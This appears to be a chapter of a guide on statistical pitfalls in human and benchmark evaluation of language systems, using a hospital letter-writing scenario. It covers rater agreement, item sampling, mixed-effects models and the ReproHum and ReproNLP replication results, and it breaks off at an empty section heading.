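If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two gaps in strength add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. A team can check this prediction against the real choices. If patients prefer C to A, no single ranking describes their preferences, and the strengths will be misleading.

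Elo points can also look more precise than they are. If model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 69%, so its Elo lead could be anywhere from 1 to 140 points.

The 60% could also mean that 60% of patients prefer model A's style in every letter, or that all patients prefer model A for the same 60% of letters. In the first case, the hospital might let patients choose a style. In the second, it could use each model for the letters that model writes better. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs several choices from each patient and several patients for each letter.

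### Two ways to count an error

August and colleagues (2022) tested three systems that wrote definitions of scientific terms. Two raters, who could look things up online, marked whether each definition contained an error. The team reported the share of definitions in which both raters found an error and the share in which at least one did. A different team repeated the experiment in 2025 with new raters. Belz and colleagues give the results of both experiments.

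| System | Both raters, original | Both raters, repeat | Either rater, original | Either rater, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In the original study, the systems ranked in the same order under both rules, but their error rates differed greatly. A reader told that 16% of the SVM system's definitions contained errors would probably trust it more than one told 38%, though both figures come from the same answers.

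In the repeat, GeDi ranked first and SVM last when an error counted only if both raters saw it, but all three systems tied when one rater was enough. The ranking under the stricter rule is weak evidence, because a gap of 6 points could easily be chance even with 300 definitions per system.

The choice of rule doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because the SVM system's error rate was about 40 points higher in the repeat under either rule.

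Which rule is better depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose each rater catches 70% of faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and the raters' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Faulty letters caught | Sound letters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two raters | 49% | 1% |
| Either of two raters | 91% | 19% |
| Any of five raters | 99.8% | 41% |

For wrong doses, the hospital could flag a letter if either rater objects and then have a pharmacist check the flagged letters. This "any rater" rule is a poor choice for an error rate that will be compared with other studies, because the rate rises with the number of raters. The average share of raters who flag a letter avoids this problem. For the SVM system in the original study, that average was 27%, halfway between 16% and 38%.

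### Measuring agreement

The same table shows how often the raters disagreed, meaning that one flagged a definition and the other did not. In the original study, they disagreed on 22% of the SVM system's definitions and agreed on 78%.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the other. Consider two raters who check 100 letters. Both pass 90, both flag 2, and they split on 8, with each rater flagging four that the other passes. They agree on 92 letters, which sounds excellent. But each rater passes 94 letters and flags 6, so if they had flagged letters at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on

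0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

or about 89%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If both raters had passed 46 letters, both had flagged another 46, and they had still disagreed on the same eight, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

In the first example, when one rater flags a letter, the other flags it only two times out of six. If the purpose is to find faulty letters, the raters agree poorly, and the 92% raw agreement hides this. Some researchers nonetheless find it odd that the same raw agreement can give such different values.

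Good agreement within a team doesn't mean that another team would get the same results. In the study of definitions, calculations from the two error rates for each system show that kappa was at least about 0.4 for every system, in both the original and the repeat. Each pair of raters therefore agreed moderately well, yet the two pairs reached very different conclusions about the SVM system. Perhaps the raters in each pair shared a standard for what counts as an error, but the standard differed between pairs.

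Correlation is another common but unsuitable measure of agreement. If one rater gives three letters 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, although they never give the same score. Krippendorff's alpha takes the difference in level into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The two scores for each letter differ by 2, so the observed disagreement, measured as the squared difference, is 4. The squared difference averaged over all pairs of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0, the same as for random scores.

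Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this when they audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight models had summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated the results for 290 sentences from 1 to 5. The correlation between any two raters was about 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat had at first described as low but positive agreement, but alpha was 0.014. One rater's average score was 2.86 and another's was 4.35.

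A low alpha doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison between models. If every rater scores every model, a harsh rater who takes one point off each score doesn't change the order of the models. In this study, though, the raters also ranked the models differently, which was a problem for the comparison.

### When disagreement is a real difference

If two clinicians disagree about whether a letter has the right dose, at least one of them is wrong, and better instructions, more raters or a third opinion can help. Two patients who disagree about whether a letter is friendly may both be right, so a majority vote would discard information about what patients want.

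A simple way to tell noise from stable differences between people is to have them rate some items twice, a few days apart. If a person's second rating often differs from the first, much of the disagreement between people is probably noise. If people mostly repeat their own ratings but differ from each other, they have different standards or tastes. *Who and What?*, a 2026 study of annotation, describes how to include both standards and tastes in a regression. A "random intercept" accounts for some people being more sensitive than others to hateful text in general, and a "random slope" accounts for a particular feature of the text affecting some people more than others.

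For each extra emoji, one emoji rater's score rose by 0.33 points, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. One of the three apparently just liked longer answers. Averaged over the three raters, models that used more emojis scored higher, and the gap between the best and worst of the eight models was about equal to the effect of two extra emojis. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with the same number of emojis for the same sentence, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

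Whether the models differed significantly depended on how the analysis treated the raters. The usual test compares the variation between models with the leftover noise in individual ratings. Values of F near 1 suggest no difference. This test gave F = 18.62, and 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but the result applies only to the opinions of these three raters. To draw a conclusion about Bangla speakers in general, the researchers compared the variation between models with how much the raters disagreed about the models. F fell to 0.59, and none of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

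With only three raters, the second test has too little power to show whether the models are equally good. Leaving out one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out a different one moved it to last.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that ranking the models reliably would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 raters may be too few, because the models' averages differed by less than the raters' disagreements alone could produce. The usual calculation therefore gives an estimate of zero for the true variation between models.

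### Why items are a sample

The same reasoning applies to items. The hospital wants to know which model will write clearer letters next year, but the study covered ten letters, and another ten might have given a different result.

In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers running experiments on language routinely treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, but analysed the words or sentences as if no others existed. According to Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Clark argued that language materials have idiosyncrasies just as people do. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, add that there are far too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to include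 them all.

For a study in which everyone responds to every item, the variance of the overall mean is

variance = σ²(person) / P + σ²(item) / I + σ²(residual) / (P × I)

Here P is the number of people and I is the number of items. The three σ terms are standard deviations. The first measures how much people differ in their average score, the second measures how much items differ in difficulty, and the third covers all other variation, such as a lapse of attention on one question. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

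The table shows standard errors for a score between 0 and 1 when the standard deviations are 0.15 for people, 0.20 for items and 0.40 for the residual.

| People | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.069 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.064 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.030 |

With ten letters, the standard error can't fall below 0.20/√10, or 0.063, however many patients take part. Increasing the number of letters from ten to 40 would make the hospital's estimate far more precise than recruiting another 4,950 patients would.

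When two models rewrite the same letters, a hard letter lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out. The precision of the comparison then depends on how much the difference between the models varies from letter to letter. If model A scores 5 points higher for clarity on average, but this advantage has a standard deviation of 10 points across letters, ten letters give a standard error of at least 3.2 points. Even with unlimited patients, the hospital couldn't be confident that model A's advantage would hold for other letters. The Mainz study had hundreds of patients but only five documents, so it is weaker evidence about medical reports in general than about those five.

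There is an exception. If the hospital sends only ten standard letters and tests all ten, it isn't sampling, and the item term disappears.

A team can also cover more items without collecting more responses. Say ten people each read ten letters. If they all read the same ten, the standard error with the figures above is 0.089. If each person reads a different ten, the study covers 100 letters and the standard error falls to 0.065. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found the same advantage in simulations of summary ratings, especially when there were few judgements. But no two people then rate the same letter, so the team can't measure agreement unless everyone also reads a few shared letters.

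Studies of language technology have often used few items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 69% of the rating-scale experiments it reviewed from a major 2019 conference tested 100 items or fewer. *The generalizability crisis* says that few psychologists treat their stimuli as a sample, even when they clearly want to generalise beyond them.

### Testing with people and items

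Ignoring the items can produce many false findings. One traditional test, F₁, averages each person's answers and treats only people as a sample. Another, F₂, averages the answers to each item and treats only items as a sample. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson ran simulations and found that in extreme cases either test's false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended one, such as 50% or more instead of 5%.

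Clark's solution was to combine the two:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

For example, a study with 31 people and 31 items might give F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 6. Each is significant at the 0.05 level, but min F′ is 3.4, which is not. Many researchers thought min F′ too cautious, and it became usual to require only that F₁ and F₂ both be significant. Barr and colleagues show that this rule still gives too many false positives when the effect varies between people and between items.

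Researchers now mostly use mixed-effects models, which estimate both kinds of variation at once. Baayen and colleagues give an example with invented reaction times from a word-recognition experiment. The average time in one condition is 522.2 milliseconds. The first person responds 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, people recognise the first word 28.3 milliseconds faster than average, and noise reduces the time by another 2.0 milliseconds. This person's time for this word is therefore 522.2 − 26.2 − 28.3 − 2.0, or about 466 milliseconds.

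The second condition is 19 milliseconds faster on average, but only 8 milliseconds faster for this person. Barr and colleagues find that a mixed-effects model without a term for such differences can have a very high false-positive rate. In the hospital's study, the analysis has to allow some patients to benefit more from model A and some letters to suit model A better, as well as allowing some patients to score higher than others.

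### Benchmarks have the same problem

A benchmark has no participants, so the person term disappears from the formula, but the item term doesn't. Having the model answer each question 100 times reduces only the residual. (Scores also vary between training runs with different seeds, which none of these formulas cover.)

The questions in a benchmark are often related as well. GSM-Symbolic, for example, contains multiple versions of each school maths problem, made by filling a template with different names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and measured how much one small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 when it used ten templates with ten versions of each.

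The ordinary error bars were about the same width in both cases. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time, but with ten templates it did so only 51% of the time. The standard correction is to multiply the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where V is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from other templates. With V = 10, the factor is 2.77, which turns a standard error of 3.4 points into 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The 100 problems were worth about as much as 13 unrelated ones.

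The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project are only slightly alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

Even when the questions are unrelated, scores are less certain than they appear on many leaderboards. If two models each get about 80% of 2,000 questions right, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points, assuming their errors are independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating such margins, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the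 margin, because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

The usual error bars are based on the assumption that averages follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

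### Scoring a model on a human task

When a model does a task designed for people, researchers can score it by its written answer to a question or by the probabilities it gives to different words.

A model judging whether sentences are grammatical might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every grammatical sentence and 0.7 for every ungrammatical one. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will answer "yes" every time and score 50% on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two kinds of sentence perfectly. The dispute over 80 English sentences described earlier was partly about this, because one team scored the models' answers and the other scored probabilities.

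Researchers also need a rule for turning a model's probabilities into scores. Longer sentences usually have lower log probabilities, because each word lowers the total. A five-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.1 has a log probability of −11.5. A ten-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.2 has a log probability of −16.1, although each of its words is more likely. Dividing by the number of words gives −2.3 and −1.6, so the ten-word sentence now scores higher. If the two sentences in a minimal pair have the same length, the total and the per-word score rank them the same way.

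Hou and colleagues compared the two methods as measures of confidence. Models answered two-choice questions and stated how confident they were. The team then reran 51 of the models and recorded the probability each gave to its chosen answer. They scored both measures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

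For the 41 models with enough usable probabilities, stated confidence scored 0.569 and probabilities scored 0.763. People's stated confidence scored 0.714. The models were therefore much worse than people at knowing when they were right if judged by stated confidence, but slightly better if judged by probabilities. The team chose the cut-off for "enough" after seeing the data, and with a looser one that included 48 models, probabilities scored 0.705, about the same as people. The two measures were only weakly related within each model (a median rank correlation of 0.16), so models often claimed to be sure on questions where their probabilities were not high.

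Written answers are the right thing to score for a hospital that wants to know whether patients can rely on a chatbot when it claims to be certain, because patients never see the model's probabilities. Probabilities are better for a researcher who wants to know whether a model contains the information at all, since a poor written answer may only mean that the model is bad at reporting it. However, comparing a model's probabilities with people's stated answers gives the model an advantage, because nobody can read the equivalent numbers from a person.

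Written answers also depend on the prompt. In Bollepally and colleagues' study of figurative language, models rated sentences from 1 to 10, first with the same instructions as people and then with a prompt that also required a number in that range and a one-sentence reason. The models' ratings generally correlated better with people's under the second prompt. A team that tries several prompts and reports only the best one will therefore make the model look more human than it would with a prompt chosen in advance.

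## Repeating a human study

If the hospital finds that patients understand model A's letters better than model B's, another hospital could check the result by giving the same letters and questions to its own patients. Until recently, researchers in language technology hardly ever repeated human evaluations in this way. In 2022, ReproHum, a UK-funded project with researchers from more than 20 institutions, began looking for published human evaluations to repeat.

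### Finding studies to repeat

For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched a leading conference and a journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They dropped papers with no human evaluation of their own, along with any evaluation that ran over a long period, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in total payments to participants, which left 116.

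Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of them, the number of participants was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. The team therefore wrote to all 116 papers' authors. Only 39% replied, and 20 sent enough to be useful. Authors who couldn't help had usually left the job, often a graduate student position, and the files were gone. After more rounds of questions, the team had complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

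Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, also estimate that about 5% of human evaluations are repeatable from public information alone, and about 20% with the original authors' help.

ReproHum found flaws in the six experiments it picked for its first batch while preparing to repeat them. The 2023 paper reports flaws in five of the six, and *ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2024) reports them in all six. The problems included bugs in the code, unclear instructions, wrongly excluded outliers and inaccurately reported results. ReproHum didn't name the papers, to protect their authors' reputations.

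Six experiments are few, but they were among the best documented in the sample, so there's little reason to think the others were sounder. Reiter (2024), in *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, suspects that evaluations with automated metrics have equally serious problems, and blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments.

A flawed experiment is awkward to repeat because a team that copies the flaw may get the same wrong answer, while a team that fixes it is no longer running the same experiment. ReproHum gave up its original plan and decided to standardise the experiments, correct them where necessary, and have two labs repeat each one. Researchers can then compare the two new studies with each other as well as with the original.

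### The common procedure

The labs follow a shared procedure, which Belz and colleagues describe in their 2025 overview of the results.

1. The project team chooses one question from the original evaluation, such as how readable the texts are, on one dataset.
2. It gets the original texts, instructions and interface from the authors. If something is still unclear, it agrees on a sensible solution that both labs will use.
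3. Each lab gets ethical approval, sets participants' pay by a common rule and fills in a standard datasheet about the experiment.
4. The lab recruits new participants and runs the experiment as the datasheet describes, without contacting the original authors or discussing it with the other lab.
5. It reports the old and new results side by side and lists any differences in how it ran the experiment.

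The labs have participants judge the same texts as the original participants did, without running the language systems again. A different result must therefore come from the participants, the way the lab presented the task, the analysis, or chance.

Keeping the labs apart stops one team's results from influencing the other's. But both labs fill in any missing detail with the project team's guess. If that guess is wrong, the two repeats could agree with each other and differ from the original for that reason alone.

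The procedure can also introduce differences. The evaluation that Dinkar and colleagues repeated had run on Mechanical Turk, where workers take single items and do as many as they like. ReproHum uses Prolific, which sent participants to an outside survey to complete 30 items in one go. The survey software also couldn't show the items in their original layout.

### Working out CV*

A team that has two sets of scores needs a way to say how close they are. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out several measures. The main one is CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples, which follows a 2022 paper by the same author. It expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean:

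CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

s* = s / c₄(n)

c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of runs (the original plus its repeats), m is the mean of their scores and s is the sample standard deviation. Standard deviations from very small samples tend to be too low, and dividing by c₄ corrects for this. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In practice only a few values of c₄ matter, such as 0.798 for two runs and 0.886 for three.

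In the study by Yao and colleagues discussed earlier, the new system's question-answer pairs received a mean readability rating of 4.71 on a 1-to-5 scale. The mean in the repeat was 3.85.

1. Subtract 1 from both scores, so that the scale starts at zero. This gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. The scores differ by 0.86, so s = 0.86/√2 = 0.608.
3. Divide by 0.798 to get s* = 0.762.
4. Multiply by 1 + 1/8, divide by 3.28 and multiply by 100. CV* is 26.14.

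With two runs, the corrections nearly cancel, so CV* is approximately the difference between the scores divided by their mean. Here, this is 0.86/3.28, or 26.2%.

For human evaluations, Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. In *QRA++*, the limit for good is about 12 for a human evaluation and 1 for an automated metric applied to the same texts. These limits reflect what earlier repeats achieved, not what a particular decision requires.

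A CV* of 26.14 is therefore "medium", but the repeat still supports the original conclusion. The reference pairs fell from 4.95 to 4.38 and the older system's from 4.08 to 3.14, so all three sets of pairs ranked in the same order as before. The second panel may have been stricter, as each study had only five raters. If raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, for example, the averages of two panels of five will typically differ by about half a point, and a gap of 0.86 wouldn't be very surprising.

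For this reason, CV* needs to be read alongside measures of whether the systems keep their order. One is the correlation between the old and new scores. Another is P, the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order both times:

P = (pairs in the same order) / (all pairs)

For the readability study, P is 3/3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three systems have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the original one time in six. With four systems, the chance is one in 24. When participants label individual texts, researchers can also treat each study as a single rater and calculate kappa or alpha between the two studies.

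A hospital choosing between two models needs a repeat of the study to rank them in the same order, but if it is checking that a model is good enough, the repeat has to produce a similar score.

Repeatability can also differ between questions within a single study. Belz describes an evaluation in which people judged news headlines for overall quality and social acceptability. For acceptability, the mean CV* was 10.46 and two of the three pairs kept their order. For quality, the mean CV* was 44.83 and the order was exactly reversed. It therefore makes little sense to call a study with several questions repeatable as a whole.

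### How the choice of zero changes the verdict

The first step in the calculation, moving the scale to start at zero, can decide whether a repeat counts as good or poor. Gu and colleagues had people rank two systems' summaries, so the average ranks lie between 1 and 2. One system, MemSum, averaged 1.38 in the original study and 1.27 and 1.49 in two repeats. Its CV* changes with the choice of zero:

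| How the scores enter the formula | Mean | CV* |
|---|---|---|
| As published, from 1 to 2 | 1.38 | 9.7 |
| Shifted to start at zero | 0.38 | 35.4 |
| Reversed, so that 0 is worst and 1 is best | 0.62 | 21.7 |

The spread is the same in all three rows, yet reproducibility could be rated good, poor or medium. Belz and colleagues use the shifted scores and describe the reproducibility of both systems' scores as medium, although 35.4 and the other system's 32.4 are above their approximate limit.

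Some shift is necessary because scores from best-worst scaling run from −100 to +100. A system near the middle has a mean close to zero, so dividing by the mean can give an enormous CV* for a change of a few points. Moving the scale to start at zero makes results from different scales easier to compare, but the same change in points then gives a larger CV* near the bottom of a scale than near the top. If the readability study had reported how far each text fell short of a perfect 5, the same ratings would have given a CV* of 119 instead of 26. A team should therefore publish the scores and the size of the change in points.

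### From a near-exact match to a failure

ReproNLP is the annual event at which teams report their repeats. In 2025, eight teams repeated six evaluations.

| Original study | What participants did | Raters in each repeat | Mean CV* | Pairs in the same order as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Picked the best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Picked the paraphrase closer in meaning | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
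| Yao and colleagues | Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Rated from 0 to 100 how much meaning a rewrite kept | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Ranked two summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| August and colleagues | Checked definitions for errors | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

(The last row uses the rule that both raters must find an error.)

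The repeat of Bai and colleagues' study matched the original more closely than any other repeat of a human evaluation that ReproNLP has recorded. No system's score differed by more than 0.02 between the two studies, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Two repeats of Hosking and Lapata's study both matched the original. Arvan and Parde (2025) ran one of them in *ReproHum*. Participants saw a question with two paraphrases of it, written by different systems, and chose the one that better kept its meaning. With 200 questions, four systems and three people for every comparison, they made 3,600 choices. Arvan and Parde used Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, paid about $15 an hour instead of $10.50, and recruited from four countries instead of two. The systems still ranked in the same order.

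Individual participants agreed only moderately (κ = 0.54), but the ranking held because each system was in 1,800 comparisons and the systems were far apart. The best won 78.5% of its comparisons and the worst 27.5%. With four nearly equal systems, the same procedure could produce a different order each time.

Of the six studies, the one by Reif and colleagues most clearly failed to replicate. Its systems rewrote sentences to make them more positive, and people rated how much of the original meaning remained, ignoring the change in tone. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ratings for 50 sentences and six sets of rewrites, one of them by people. The average score fell from 84 to 63, and the system that had originally come first, with about 90, came last with 46.

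The figure of 6 out of 15 overstates how much the ranking changed. Five of the nine pairs that did not keep their order involve the system that went from first to last. The other four are between rewrites that had been within 1.5 points of each other in the original study, including one exact tie, so there was hardly any order to preserve. The original paper gave its results only as a bar chart, so Onderková and colleagues had to estimate these scores by counting pixels. But the repeat did contradict one of the original paper's main conclusions, that its own method was rated about as highly as human writers. In the repeat, the human rewrites scored nearly 10 points higher.

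Onderková and colleagues suspect that the lack of a training session was partly to blame. The original study used professional annotators, who first rated ten examples and could ask the researchers questions. The repeat used Prolific participants, who could do neither. It isn't obvious how to judge whether a sentence has kept its meaning when its mood has changed, and the new raters hardly agreed (α = 0.10). The original paper doesn't report agreement, so its raters may have agreed no more than the new ones. People may also expect more from AI than they did in 2021, when the original study took place. If so, some human scores will go out of date even when the texts stay the same.

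### When the raters disagree with themselves

Dinkar and colleagues went further than most teams in looking for the cause of a mismatch. In the original study, participants saw two continuations of a text and chose the more fluent one or called them equal. The researchers compared the main system, DExperts, with four others. In the repeat, 96 people judged 960 pairs, with three people judging each pair. They chose "equal" less often than the original raters, so DExperts won more comparisons against every rival. Against DAPT, for example, its share of wins rose from 26% to 42%.

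The paper gives CV* values of 26.0 and 46.9 for two of the four comparisons, and 0.09 and 0.08 for the others. The last two must be mistakes, because the formula gives about 24 for one pair of scores (37% and 47%) and about 22 for the other (36% and 45%). Readers can find the error from the published scores, but from the CV* values alone, those two comparisons would have looked like almost perfect matches.

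Dinkar and colleagues then took four of their 32 batches, the two with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest, and increased the number of raters from three to 20. This changed the winner of the comparison with DAPT. Agreement in the four batches had ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 with three raters, but ranged only from 0.12 to 0.23 with 20, so most of the apparent difference between the batches had been due to chance.

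They also asked the 12 original raters of these batches to repeat the task about a month later, and seven did. Agreement between their first and second answers was only 0.46. If participants often change their minds about which text is more fluent, we can't expect a new group of three to match the old one. A fuller definition of fluency didn't clearly help. Checking a few participants' consistency before the main study would be much less work than discovering the problem in a repeat.

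### What goes with a closer repeat

Belz and colleagues bring together 26 results from ReproNLP between 2023 and 2025. They find that repeat studies tend to match the original results more closely when they have more raters, fewer response options, and relative judgements (choosing between outputs) instead of direct ratings. All three patterns are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

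The clearest pattern is that results vary less between runs when there are more raters. Eleven of the results come from evaluations with six or fewer raters in every run. Eight of these have a CV* above 25, and the three exceptions all come from one paper. Nearly all the results from evaluations with seven or more raters are below 23. This is statistically expected, since one strict or generous rater has less effect on a larger group's average.

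The evidence about response options is weaker. Seven of the nine results with a CV* below 11 came from evaluations with three options or fewer, but so did ten of the other 17.

Relative judgements have a mean CV* of 16.35, compared with 23.06 for direct ratings. However, two very poor results raise the mean for direct ratings, and the median is higher for relative judgements (20.5) than for direct ratings (18.2). Relative judgements still have an advantage when only the order of the systems matters, because stricter raters can lower every system's direct ratings, as happened in the repeat of Reif and colleagues' study, but can't lower every system's best-worst score. For the same reason, a best-worst study can't show whether people's standards have changed.

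None of this shows that adding raters or removing options would make a given study more repeatable, because nobody assigned these features at random. Studies with many raters mostly used crowd workers, who tend to get simple tasks, and those may be easier to repeat regardless of the number of raters. The 26 results also come from only about 18 papers, and several of them share raters. Some results have one repeat and others two, which makes their CV* values harder to compare.

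A low average can raise CV* and make results look less repeatable than they are. The two worst results in the collection, 149.72 and 84.78, both come from asking people to count either redundancies or contradicted facts. Counting may be hard to repeat, but the evaluation that counted contradicted facts also counted supported facts, using the same design, and the CV* for those was only 11.88. One likely explanation is that contradictions were rarer. If a text has 0.5 contradictions on average in one study and 1 in the next, CV* is 66, while the same change of 0.5, from 5 supported facts to 5.5, gives 9.5.

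A better test would randomly assign participants to different versions of one evaluation, for example with two options or seven, and then repeat every version. The original plan for ReproHum was a controlled comparison across several studies, but too few published studies were usable.

### Model judges as arbiters

When a repeat contradicts the original study, or two repeats contradict each other, it's hard to know which to believe. In 2025, Belz and colleagues tried using language models as judges to decide. They gave the models the human raters' instructions, with small changes such as a fixed answer format. They used as many different models as there had been raters per item, and combined the answers as the original study had. If the models agreed strongly with each other and with one of the conflicting studies, Belz and colleagues considered that study more likely to be right.

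They did this for three evaluations. On errors in scientific definitions, the models' ranking of the systems matched the original study's but not the repeat's. On Reif and colleagues' rewrites, the results were inconclusive because the models agreed with the original study on 10 of the 15 pairs and with the repeat on 9, but their scores were closer to the repeat's.

The models ranked MemSum above the other summarisation system, which matches the original study and the first repeat but not the second repeat. The average ranks were 1.33 for MemSum and 1.35 for the other system, so a few different answers would have reversed the order. With only two systems, a random ranking would also have an even chance of matching either result.

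A clear result from the models can be useful evidence on a factual question, such as whether a definition contains an error, but on a matter of taste both groups of raters may be right. Belz and colleagues partly acknowledge this, cautioning that a study whose results differ from the models' may have been run well but with an unusual group of raters.

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because models learn from overlapping data and may share the same preferences. Researchers also use human studies to check whether model judges can be trusted, so if they discard human results that conflict with the models' judgments, the judges will look more accurate than they are. When a question matters enough to settle, it's better to recruit more people, as Dinkar and colleagues did. The models' judgments can help researchers decide which evaluations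 are worth that cost.

### The SCORE project

Other fields have repeated studies on a much larger scale. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

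The main results on repeat studies come from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, Nature, April 2026), which tested 274 claims from 164 papers with new data. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers replicated. A paper with several claims could count as a partial success. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

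Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the project repeated only studies with positive results. Suppose 100 teams study the same small effect. Those who happen to overestimate it are more likely to get a significant result, so the significant results will overstate the effect on average, and repeats will usually find a smaller one.

Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 criteria for success to the same results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion.

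How many of the six ReproNLP 2025 evaluations were repeated successfully depends on the criterion. Two had a mean CV* below 10. In three, every repeat kept the systems in their original order. Four had a CV* below 30, including the one in which the best system became the worst. A team planning a repeat should therefore choose its criterion before it sees the new data.

SCORE also included reanalyses, but data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers at least approximately reproduced the original result for 74% of the 143 papers they tested, and for 91% of those with both shared data and shared code. Researchers can therefore fail to reproduce a result even without recruiting new participants.

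SCORE's 49% is the success rate among papers that it repeated. It isn't comparable to ReproHum's 13%, which is the share of papers with enough information and low enough costs for a repeat to be considered.

The ReproNLP success rate of three out of six, or 50%, can't be meaningfully compared with SCORE's either, although the two are close. With six evaluations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. SCORE looked for a significant effect, while the ReproNLP figure counts unchanged rankings, even if the original differences between systems weren't significant. Most of SCORE's repeats were also large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size, whereas several of ReproHum's had as few raters as the originals.

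ReproHum's test is easier in one respect, because its participants judge exactly the same texts as those in the original study. A repeat can therefore match the original results perfectly without showing that the ranking would hold for other texts.

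## How repeating a human study differs from repeating a training experiment

Suppose a hospital trains an existing model further on its clearest letters and reports that patients understand the new model's letters better. Another hospital could check this by giving the same letters to its own patients, or by training a model the same way and seeing whether it writes equally clear letters. Papers whose main claim is that a training method gives better results often need only the second check, because they measure the improvement with benchmarks.

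Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training texts. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so researchers can repeat them by using the same seed, but a study with human participants has no equivalent of a seed.

| | Human study | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What changes from run to run | The people, and sometimes the items | The seed, the data order and the hardware |
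| What authors can release | Texts, instructions, survey pages and anonymous answers | Code, data and the trained model |
| What others can rerun | The analysis | The analysis, the tests of the trained model and, at a cost, the training |
| What a repeat mostly costs | Participants' time | Computing time |
| What often prevents a repeat | Missing details of the procedure | Missing or broken code, or too little computing power |

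### Three levels of repetition

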